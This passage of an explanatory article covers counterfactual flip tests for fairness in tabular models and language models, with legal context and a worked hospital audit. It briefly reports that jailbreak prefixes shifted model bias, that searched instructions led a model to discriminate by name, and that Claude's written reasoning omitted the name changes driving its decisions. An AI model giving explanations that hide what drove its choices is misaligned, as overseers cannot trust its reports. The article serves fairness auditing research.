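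Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that these critics overlook what causal models can do, since a correctly specified model accounts for how changing the attribute affects all the others. This is a good answer to the complaint that salary stays fixed, but not to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who deny that a model of this form can be correct. Alvarez and Ruggieri also accept that the causal model has no ground truth, and they treat it as a view of the problem that the people involved have agreed on. They assume that no unrecorded factor influences several variables at once, which they admit is hard to test.

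The choice of model can decide the result, and the woman's application doesn't show which model is right. If an expert put the effect of gender on salary at $3,000 instead of $15,000, her counterfactual salary would be $93,000 and her balance $26,100. Her score would be $223,500, and the bank would still reject her.

### What a flip does measure

A flip test can avoid this dispute by checking only whether the model's output depends on the value in the gender field. The model accepts either value, so this question has a definite answer for every input, and we can find it without a theory of gender or a causal model. Hospital clerks sometimes enter the wrong gender for a patient, and the flip gap is exactly the resulting change in the predicted wait.

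The criticism does apply to stronger readings of the result. A 12-minute gap doesn't show that the patient's prediction would have been 12 minutes shorter if she had been a man, because her other fields might have been different too. A gap of zero is even easier to misread, as the bank's rule shows.

The narrow question is still worth asking, since a law or policy may forbid any use of the field. But it is a question about software, so D has the same limit however careful the search.

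### Comparing neighbourhoods

Counterfactual situation testing, which Alvarez and Ruggieri introduced in 2023, combines the causal approach with recorded decisions. For a woman with a complaint, it finds the k women in the records who are most like her. It then calculates her male counterfactual and finds the k men most like him, whereas ordinary situation testing looks for men who resemble the woman herself. If the bank rejected a larger share of the women than of the men, counterfactual situation testing flags a possible case of discrimination.

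The researchers tried the method on a simulated loan dataset and on records of 21,790 law school applicants. They wrote the decision rules themselves, and neither rule used gender or race. The table shows how many people each method flagged when k was 15. Counterfactual fairness flags a rejected person whose counterfactual would have been accepted.

| People tested | Situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing | Counterfactual fairness |
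|---|---|---|---|
| Women, loans | 55 (3.2%) | 288 (16.8%) | 376 (22.0%) |
| Non-white applicants, law school | 33 (0.9%) | 256 (7.3%) | 231 (6.6%) |
| Women, law school | 77 (0.8%) | 78 (0.8%) | 56 (0.6%) |

The causal step made a large difference for the loans and for race, but almost none for gender in law school admissions, presumably because the attributes differ in how strongly they affect the other fields in the fitted equations. The researchers had built a penalty for women into the loan data, and the women's rejection rate fell from 60.9% to 38.7% once the causal model removed it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a bias when the causal model is right, but not how it performs when the model is wrong.

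The 55 loan cases that ordinary situation testing found must come from imperfect matches, where the nearest men were slightly richer than the nearest women. A rule that ignores gender gives a man and a woman with identical finances the same decision.

Using groups also shows how typical a single comparison is. One woman's own decision didn't count as a violation of counterfactual fairness, but the bank had rejected 75% of the group around her and nobody in the group around her counterfactual. She may have been a borderline case. But the totals in the table count any difference above zero, so one extra rejection among 15 women is enough for a case to be included. Alvarez and Ruggieri also calculate confidence intervals, and some of the cases they list are inconclusive.

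In a 2025 extension, Alvarez and Ruggieri tested several attributes together. They found that checking separately for discrimination by gender and by race misses discrimination against people at the intersection of the two, such as non-white women. European law currently recognises only discrimination on each attribute separately.

### When the model never receives the attribute

Any model without a gender field has a D of zero, as Model C did despite its five-minute disparity between groups. A developer could therefore get a perfect result by deleting the gender column and retraining, even if the new model recovers much of the same information from the remaining fields.

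A test can change other fields along with the sensitive attribute, as *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does when creating pairs. Some of these changes keep the record consistent, such as changing "husband" to "wife" when the sex changes. They remove one source of unrealistic pairs and require no theory of how gender affects people's lives. Other changes reflect causal links and require a model of how the data arose.

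Their main example is a small hiring program that uses only years of experience and the rank of the applicant's college, where a lower number is better. It hires anyone from a college ranked 5 or better, and anyone else whose experience minus college rank is above −5. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to the college rank. An applicant outside that group with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16 has a difference of −3, so the program hires them. If the same applicant belonged to that group, the rank would be 21 and the difference −8, so the program would reject them.

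An ordinary flip test would find no cases, because the program has no ethnicity input. With the adjusted ranks, the decision changed for 2,250 of 30,000 applicants, or 7.5%. Akash and colleagues then learned rules that describe where this happens and used them to override or withhold the program's decisions, which left two cases. The adjustment is exactly right here because the code that generates the applicants sets the effect of ethnicity, but real admissions or hiring data come with no such code.

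A tester without a causal model can vary proxies directly. In Model C, changing the area where a patient lives moves the prediction by ten minutes. For a model that works with text, the proxy might be a name. The same search methods work with the proxy in place of the sensitive attribute, but the result is harder to interpret. Income, for instance, can help a lender predict repayment even though it also correlates with gender. The gap shows how much the model relies on the proxy, but someone still has to decide whether that reliance is justified.

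Another approach avoids both flipping the attribute and making up inputs. Mamman and colleagues describe fAux, a method that trains a second model to estimate the sensitive attribute from the other fields, then compares the two models' gradients at existing records. If the changes that raise the second model's estimate that an applicant is a woman also lower her loan score, the lender's model is probably using information about gender, even without a gender field. The comparison doesn't show whether that use is justified.

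## Can the same search be run on language models?

A search for the largest flip gap can also run on a language model, a program that reads a text (the prompt) and writes a reply. The search needs only inputs that can be changed and outputs that can be compared. But a prompt usually has no gender or race field to flip, so the tester has to put the person's group into words. The tester also has to choose among practically unlimited prompts and turn each reply into a number. The reply may change when the model receives the same prompt again, so a search can find large gaps even in a model with no bias.

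### Putting a group into words

A tester can state the group outright, change the pronouns, or use a name that people associate with the group, and the choice affects the results. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, wrote about 400 questions that stated the user's sex, race or religion, then replaced the statement with a name typical of that group. Bias scores across nine models fell by about 40% on average. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a subtler signal, a résumé line about belonging to a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges, although a college can also signal prestige or region.

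A different reply isn't always unfair. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) excludes questions such as how to prepare for becoming a parent, where good advice may depend on the person's sex. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) provides about 2,500 pairs of prompts, labelled by whether the correct answer depends on the person's group. Without such exclusions or labels, a search for the largest difference could easily return many medical questions whose answers should differ between groups.

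Depending on the task, the number to compare may come from a yes/no decision, a salary or a score out of 100. For some models, the tester can also see the probability p of "yes" and convert it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If p drops from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still yes, but the log-odds fall from 2.9 to 1.7. To score longer replies, the tester needs a classifier or a second language model, and its mistakes become part of the measured gap. Chaudhary and colleagues' gender-bias detector agreed with people in 76% of cases.

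### Templates and metamorphic relations

The simplest way to generate tests is to fill the blanks in a template with different groups. The tester then needs a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a given change in the input should affect the output. A flip test uses the rule that the output should stay the same if only the group changes. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) adds rules for removing, negating, shuffling and paraphrasing parts of a prompt.

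Srinivasan and Abdel (2025), in *GenFair*, combine the two in six steps:

1. Fill 15 templates with attributes such as religion, ethnicity, occupation and income, which gives 3,000 sentences.
2. Sort the values of each attribute into classes and write variants that cover them.
3. Mutate the sentences by intensifying, negating or substituting an attribute.
4. Push attributes to their extremes, for example from old to young or from no children to many.
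5. Apply one of eight metamorphic relations to produce a follow-up prompt.
6. Classify the tone of both replies as happy, sad, angry and so on, and record a fault if the tones break the rule.

This produced 37,000 starting prompts, of which the researchers used the first 7,000. GenFair found faults in 73% of pairs with GPT-4 and 69% with Llama 3. Plain templates found faults in 54% and 51%, and ASTRAEA, an earlier tool that builds sentences from a grammar, in 39% and 36%.

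These percentages don't show how often the models discriminate, because the paired prompts can differ in more than the person's group. In the paper's worked example, the first prompt describes a female beginner engineer in severe financial hardship, and the follow-up describes a male senior engineer whose hardship is no longer severe. A more cheerful reply to the second prompt could have nothing to do with gender. In another example, the first nurse is recognised for exceptional care and the second is not.

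GenFair also collects only one reply per prompt. The paper gives the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, as 0.7 in one place and 0 in another. At 0.7, a reply's tone could change even if the prompt didn't. One of the eight relations only reorders a description, turning a "talented, elderly Japanese chef" into an "elderly, Japanese, talented chef". The rate of tone changes for that relation would have been a useful baseline, but GenFair counts those changes as fairness faults too.

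### Searching for prompts that produce large differences

Staab and colleagues run a genetic search in which a language model writes and revises the questions. The search shifts its effort towards topics where earlier questions scored well. A judge model reads the replies for all groups together and rates the strength of the bias (B, from 1 to 5), the relevance of the group to the question (R, from 1 to 5), how openly the reply acknowledges the bias (A, from 1 to 5), and whether the difference comes from a refusal to answer one group (F, from 0 to 1). The fitness is

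B × (1 − R/5) × (1 − A/5) × (1 − F/2).

A reply with B = 4, R = 1, A = 1 and no refusal scores 2.56. If the difference comes entirely from a refusal, the score halves to 1.28. The search saves every question that scores above 1.8, so it collects many examples, as most tools for tabular data do.

The researchers ran the search against five models, filtered the questions by hand, and gave the remaining ones to nine other models. One question asked for an email proposing how three founders should split their company's equity. Grok-4 suggested 40% for a male user and an equal share of 33% for a female user. On the questions testing for bias by sex, average bias scores ranged from 1.41 for GPT-5 to 1.95 for Qwen3-235B, and more than 65% of these questions got a biased reply from at least one model. Because the search selected questions for bias, these figures are weak evidence of how biased the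 models are in ordinary conversations.

A search can also vary the model's instructions while keeping the applications fixed. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested the language model Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. With ordinary instructions, the model approved 27.13% of the Black-named applications and 27.27% of the White-named ones. The decision differed in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one, which is consistent with chance.

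They then had a second model propose new instructions and scored each by the gap in average approval probability, with a small penalty for changing the White applicants' approval rate. These are the approval rates under the best instructions from each of four runs, on 500 pairs they had not used in the search.

| Run | White-associated names | Black-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 10.0% |
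| 2 | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 17.8% |

None of the winning instructions mentioned race, and only those from the first two runs told the model to consider the applicant's name. The large gaps therefore show that the model can easily be led to discriminate by name, but not that it would do so under a lender's normal instructions.

### Bounding how often replies are biased

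Chaudhary and colleagues argue that a language model will always give a biased reply to some prompt, so a worst-case guarantee is impossible. Their method, LLMCert-B, instead bounds the probability that the replies to a random set of paired prompts are unbiased. It draws 50 sets from a chosen distribution, counts those with unbiased replies, and computes a 95% confidence interval by the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. It needs only black-box access to the model. *Lumos* (2025), a newer certification framework, includes the same kind of test.

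If all 50 sets are unbiased, the lower bound is 0.025^(1/50), or 93%, so up to 7% of cases could still be biased. Getting that figure below 1% would take 368 sets, all of them unbiased.

The result also depends on the distribution. In the experiments, both prompts in a pair began with the same random prefix. Without a prefix, GPT-4 gave unbiased replies 99.8% of the time on prompts about men and women in various professions. When the prefixes were variations on known jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safety training, the average lower and upper bounds on that rate were 80% and 96%. For Mistral-7B, they were 22% and 42%. These certificates bound how often bias occurs, so they are closer to the tail measures above than to an upper bound on D.

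### Hiring decisions, and what context does to them

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 whether to invite candidates to a phone screen. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real job postings. The two profiles in a pair differed only in the name, which was typically White in one and typically Black in the other. The table shows three of these models and, in the last row, the mortgage results under ordinary instructions. A positive average gap means the model favoured White names.

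| Model | Average signed gap (points) | Pairs with different decisions | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 5.8% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 15.2% | 1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 2.3% | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B (mortgages) | +0.13 | 1.5% | 1 |

D is 1 for all four models, so it can't distinguish them. The direction of the differences is more informative. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. If race made no difference, we would expect about 698 each way, give or take 19, so chance can't explain the imbalance. Of the 13 newer models, none significantly favoured White names and nine significantly favoured Black names, or seven after correcting for testing many models.

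Realistic details can change the result a great deal. Karvonen and Marks started with simple prompts that warned models against bias, and found gaps close to zero. They then added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same warnings in place, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

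Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference. Across the whole study, average gaps reached 12 points. The largest gap for one combination of model, context and warning was 15 points, but part of that may be luck because it is the maximum over many combinations.

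The models' explanations didn't reveal the problem. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

### The largest of many random gaps

Suppose a model scores candidates out of 100, and its scores for the same résumé vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. If the model ignores race and gender completely and its scores are normally distributed, the largest absolute gap will typically be as follows.

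| Flip pairs tested | One score per résumé | Average of 25 scores per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.0 | 2.8 |

A tester who tries 10,000 pairs should therefore expect the largest gap to be about 11 points even with no bias, because the search picks out the largest random difference. The average signed gap over the same pairs would almost certainly be within 0.1 points of zero, because random differences cancel in an average.

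For the hospital models, every gap the search found was a lower bound on D. That guarantee fails when a model's outputs are random, because the gap that matters is the difference between the two average scores, and a single pair of scores can greatly overstate it. A genetic search that never retests its candidates makes the overstatement worse, because a prompt that got one lucky score stays in the population and becomes a parent.

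While Staab and colleagues were developing their search, random variation made some questions look biased. They now collect three replies per group, which reduces the noise by about 42%. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) likewise averages a prompt's score over several generated images.

Searching with one score per résumé and then rerunning only the most extreme pairs needs far fewer replies than averaging 25 scores for every résumé. Suppose the tester picks the top 50 of the 10,000 pairs and collects 100 fresh scores for each résumé. This takes 10,000 more replies, half as many as the search itself. The standard error of each gap is then 0.28 points, and the largest of 50 random gaps would be about 0.7. If a pair's gap falls from 11 points to 0.3, the original gap was noise, but if it falls only to 4, the difference is real. The tester must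 leave the original scores out of the new average, since those scores are why the pair was selected.

### Comparing with changes that leave the group alone

Setting the temperature to 0 mostly removes the randomness, but gaps can still be misleading because language models also react to small changes in wording that have nothing to do with a person's group. Changing the group in a text means changing its words, so a gap may come from the wording instead. This complicates the argument in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) that bias can be measured in a single case for a language model, unlike for a person, because a tester can hold everything else constant.

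In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant.

They recommend comparing every group change with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text, such as replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense". The shares should match because heavier paraphrasing changes more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, changing 5% of the text altered 6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, and changing 60% altered 14%.

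The effect of an edit needs to be compared with the effect of paraphrasing the prompt, as well as with the variation from rerunning it. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model, medical question and type of edit. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but in only two of those 14 did it also change them more than paraphrasing did. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop.

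The paraphrase test can also miss a bias that is consistent but modest. In 70 decision scenarios, describing a person as Black instead of White raised Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect relative to paraphrasing, but their test compared the sizes of the changes and ignored their direction. Such a test can fail to distinguish a race change that mostly raises the log-odds from paraphrases that raise them in some scenarios and lower them in others. The same researchers did find a bias when they tested direction. Changing a biography from male to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, although it rarely changed the answer.

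When a name indicates a person's group, the natural control is to swap it for another name from the same group. Tripathy and Buckmann did this when they studied Gemma's internal processing, and found that same-race swaps changed it much less than swaps between races. Gao and colleagues report no such control, so some of their pairs may differ because of the particular names rather than the group.

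A tester who reports a maximum should compare it with the maximum from an equal number of same-group swaps, since the largest of 10,000 gaps will usually exceed the largest of 100. To check an individual pair, the tester can try more names. For example, a résumé might average 66 with one White-associated name and 58 with one Black-associated name, over 100 fresh scores each. The tester then tries ten more names from each group. If the White-associated names all score around 66 and the Black-associated ones around 58, the gap holds across the two groups. If all 20 score around 66, the model is reacting to something about the name that averaged 58.

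## What can an auditor conclude from an extreme pair?

Suppose an auditor finds a flip pair with a 41-minute gap and gets the same two predictions on a second try. The model's output for that input must depend on the sensitive attribute, because nothing else differs between the two inputs. If a model's replies vary at random, the auditor needs repeated runs to establish even this, and any other claim about the model needs other evidence.

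| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model uses gender for this input | One reproducible flip pair |
| The largest gap is at least 41 minutes | The same pair |
| No gap is larger than 41 minutes | A certified upper bound |
| Few patients have a gap this large | A random sample of real patients |
| Women get longer predictions on average | Average predictions for real women and men |
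| The longer prediction is wrong | Actual waits of similar patients |

An auditor who finds no large gap can't conclude that the model is fair, because the search may have missed one and proxies for group membership can still produce a disparity between groups.

Complaints about bias often start from a comparison of two real people. Gursoy and Kakadiaris recall that Apple and Goldman Sachs faced public criticism after Apple Card users reported lower credit limits for women, though an official investigation found no proof of sex discrimination. Some complaints came from married couples who had compared their limits. Spouses can have different credit histories, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of sex. A flip pair can isolate that effect, but only if the model has a field for sex.

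### The appeal to outsiders, and what companies do

An auditor needs only black-box access to run a flip test, which suits outside auditors because they often can't see a company's training data or code. The auditor can make up the inputs, so nobody has to hand over patient records. The company can rerun the pair in seconds, so the existence of the gap is hard to dispute.

A pair also helps the developer find the cause of the gap. With a random forest, they can run both inputs through every tree, list the trees whose predictions differ, and look up the training patients behind those predictions. If three patients who came on nights with unusually long waits account for most of the gap, stronger regularisation may remove it. If hundreds of records show the same pattern, the hospital should find out why those patients waited longer. An average difference of three minutes between women and men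 doesn't point to any particular tree or record.

There is little sign that companies run such searches, although the evidence is thin. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 data scientists, testers, programmers, designers and others at a large South American software company in June and July 2024. The interviewees worked on four projects: sign-language translation, predictive models for the energy industry, language models in education, and facial recognition.

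Their methods were mostly ad hoc. Teams adjusted a model over many rounds of feedback, tried to balance the training data, and checked measures such as accuracy and recall. The closest they came to a flip test was changing people's characteristics in the test data. One interviewee described adding people with different skin tones and watching how the algorithm responded. None of the strategies in the study involved searching for the largest gap. Several interviewees said they had not thoroughly tested how their models handled extreme changes in the data.

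Interviewees blamed pressure to deliver quickly, a lack of suitable tools and metrics, and too little data on under-represented groups. A black-box search could help with the lack of data because it can generate its own inputs. But the study covers a single company, and banks and hospitals may work differently. None of the four projects was a loan, hiring or waiting-time model, the kinds most search tools test.

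### How the test relates to the law

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of their group, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without enough justification. European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination.

A flip pair resembles evidence of disparate treatment. Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race or sex. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, links those words to but-for causation, meaning that the decision would have been different if the person's group had been different. A flip test checks this for the group field on a form, but not for all the ways that belonging to the group has affected the person's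 life.

The resemblance is imperfect because disparate treatment usually involves intent, and nobody may have intended what a trained model learned. Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) summarises a proposal by Edwin Eboigbe to sort cases by their cause. A rule somebody wrote into the code falls under disparate treatment, and a pattern the model learned from skewed data falls under disparate impact. If a developer never tested whether a design choice could lead to discrimination, the relevant theory is a duty to investigate, which is still underdeveloped. A flip pair alone doesn't reveal the cause, since either a line of code or a few old records could produce the same gap.

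Other rules require figures that a flip test can't supply. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. As with the three invented emergency departments, a tool can have a low ratio when D is zero, or a ratio close to 1 when D is very large.

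US federal agencies moved away from disparate impact during 2026:

- **Employment.** The Justice Department opinion, dated 9 June, calls the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional. It limits liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November, with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December.
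- **Credit.** A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that took effect on 21 July removes disparate impact from the regulation on equal credit opportunity. As Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports, the bureau had already turned to looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.
- **Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

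None of this repeals the laws. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the credit law. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that state laws are unchanged. Attorneys general of 14 states, including New York and California, maintain in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that federal agencies can't rewrite laws passed by Congress.

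Federal regulators want direct evidence after these changes, but flip pairs may be of little use to them in credit scoring. US lenders generally may not use race or sex in a credit score, so a lender that follows this rule has a D of zero however much its model relies on proxies. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI hiring tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Disparate-impact law lets a court ask whether such a tool measures what the job requires, without first finding out what anyone intended.

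The European Union's AI Act addresses bias mainly by placing duties on developers. Article 10, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The article doesn't prescribe a flip test or any other fairness measure.

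These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that postponed them, explains that technical standards and national assessment frameworks were both late.

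The same law already makes some audits easier. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems could rely on the Act's special permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, to detect and correct bias. Now organisations that use those systems can too, as can developers and users of other AI systems. They may use the permission only where strictly necessary, and it doesn't require them to look for bias. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. An auditor can therefore run the search on invented people but may need real records to compare outcomes by ethnicity.

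### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a hospital has 90,000 emergency visits a year. Its wait-time model is a random forest with 15 fields, one of which records gender as "female" or "male". The regional health authority has hired an auditor who can query the model.

1. **Fix the test domain and the harmful gap.** The auditor lists the permitted range of every field and rules out a few impossible combinations, such as an empty department with a long queue. Emergency doctors advise that an extra 15 minutes could persuade some patients to leave, so 15 minutes becomes the threshold. The auditor records all this before the first query, because anyone who has seen the results can choose a threshold that gives the verdict they want.

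2. **Search with a stated budget.** The auditor runs the genetic search five times with different random starting points and 200,000 predictions per run, then gives random testing the same total. Four genetic runs reach 41 minutes and the fifth reaches 36. Random testing reaches 19. The most extreme input is a 91-year-old in triage category 4 who arrives at 3 a.m. with two people waiting. The model predicts 74 minutes for a woman and 33 for a man.

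3. **Repeat the extreme pairs.** The auditor reruns the 20 largest gaps and gets the same results. They also check that the audited model reproduces 100 predictions that the hospital gave to patients last week, in case the developer supplied a different version. Changing one field at a time shows that 17 of the 20 pairs belong to a single region: patients aged 88 or over in category 4 who arrive between 2 and 5 a.m. when fewer than five people are waiting.

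4. **Check realism.** The other three pairs are small children who arrive from a nursing home, so the auditor reports them separately. Two nurses look through the remaining 17, mixed with 17 real records, and can't tell which are which. Hospital staff then search last year's visits and find four in the region. Flipping gender on these four gives gaps between 22 and 39 minutes. Three of the patients were women, so they saw the longer estimate.

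5. **Estimate prevalence on a separate random sample.** The hospital draws 3,000 of last year's visits at random and removes the names. The developer trained the model on earlier years, so it has not seen these records. The auditor flips gender on each one. The largest gap is 9 minutes.

6. **Report group disparities alongside.** The sample contains 1,560 women and 1,440 men, with average predictions of 41 and 38 minutes. The difference is 3 minutes, give or take 1.4. Changing "male" to "female" adds only 0.4 minutes on average for either group, so the other 2.6 minutes come from differences in the other fields, such as when women and men arrive. The auditor also compares the predictions with actual waits, because a model can do well on one group measure and badly on another. Perera and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts. One analysis found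 no bias by the disparate-impact measure, but others found the tool unfair when they compared error rates.

The auditor can now report that gender changes some predictions by at least 41 minutes, and that at least four of last year's visits had a gap above the threshold. The auditor can also use the clean sample of 3,000 to set an upper limit on the number of such visits.

### What a clean sample of 3,000 visits shows

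If a share p of visits have a gap above 15 minutes, a random sample of 3,000 visits includes none of them with probability (1 − p)^3000. This probability is 5% when p is about 0.1%, and lower when p is larger. If the sample has no large gaps, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 0.1%, or about 90 visits a year. Together with the four known cases, this puts last year's total between 4 and about 90.

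If none of n random cases shows the problem, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The three is rounded from 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20. If one of the 3,000 visits had shown a large gap, the limit would have been about 4.7/n, or 0.16%. With two, it would have been about 6.3/n, or 0.21%.

The limit covers all patients together and can be far too low for a small group. If 2% of the hospital's patients are Indigenous, the sample contains about 60 of them. Finding no large gap among 60 people shows only that the share in that group is below 5%. About 1,800 Indigenous patients visit each year, so the hospital could test all of them. If the auditor could run all 90,000 visits through the model, they could count last year's total instead of estimating it. Sampling is useful when privacy rules or the cost of queries prevent that.

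The rule doesn't work for inputs that a search has chosen, because it assumes that every input is an independent draw from the hospital's patients. The five genetic runs tried about 500,000 inputs, but many were variations on a few earlier ones, so all of them could miss a region that contains 1% of real patients. Even if the runs had found no gap above 15 minutes, an auditor couldn't calculate 3/500,000 and report a rate below 0.0006%.

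Drawing every input uniformly at random from the test domain would make the draws independent, but they still wouldn't represent patients. In the Melbourne models, country of birth has 293 possible values, so a gender gap that affected only people born in Australia would show up in about 0.3% of draws, yet it could affect a large share of the hospitals' patients. The rule of three would give a valid limit on the share of the test domain affected, but the hospitals need to know the share of their patients affected.

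The sample also has to stay separate from the search. If the auditor had started the search from the 3,000 records and then adjusted the threshold or the model based on the results, a clean result on those same records would not come from a fair test.

### How a developer could game the test

The hospital tells the developer to fix the 41-minute gap. The quickest fix, which needs no retraining, is to run every patient through the model twice, once as a woman and once as a man, and show the average of the two predictions. The 91-year-old then gets an estimate of 53.5 minutes either way, and D falls to zero for every possible input. But the disparity between women and men only falls from 3 minutes to 2.6, because women's average prediction falls by 0.2 minutes and men's rises by 0.2.

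Averaging removes the model's direct use of gender, which may be all that a law or policy requires. A less honest developer could delete the gender field, train a second model to guess gender from the remaining fields, and feed the guess into the original forest. The combined system has no gender input, so its D is also zero. But if the guess is right 90% of the time, whatever the size of a patient's gap, the disparity returns to 2.9 minutes. Most 91-year-old women who arrive at 3 a.m. would again see an estimate of 74 minutes.

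The same thing can happen unintentionally when a developer drops the gender column and retrains, so the audit includes group disparities even when every flip gap is zero. The auditor can also flip likely proxies, for example by changing the reason for the visit from a complaint seen mostly in women to one seen mostly in men and checking whether the 91-year-old's estimate drops by 41 minutes again.

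A developer who receives the full list of extreme pairs could add exceptions for just those inputs. The auditor can give half of the pairs to the developer to trace and keep the rest for testing the repaired model. A new search from new starting points would show whether the repair has removed the large gaps or only moved them.
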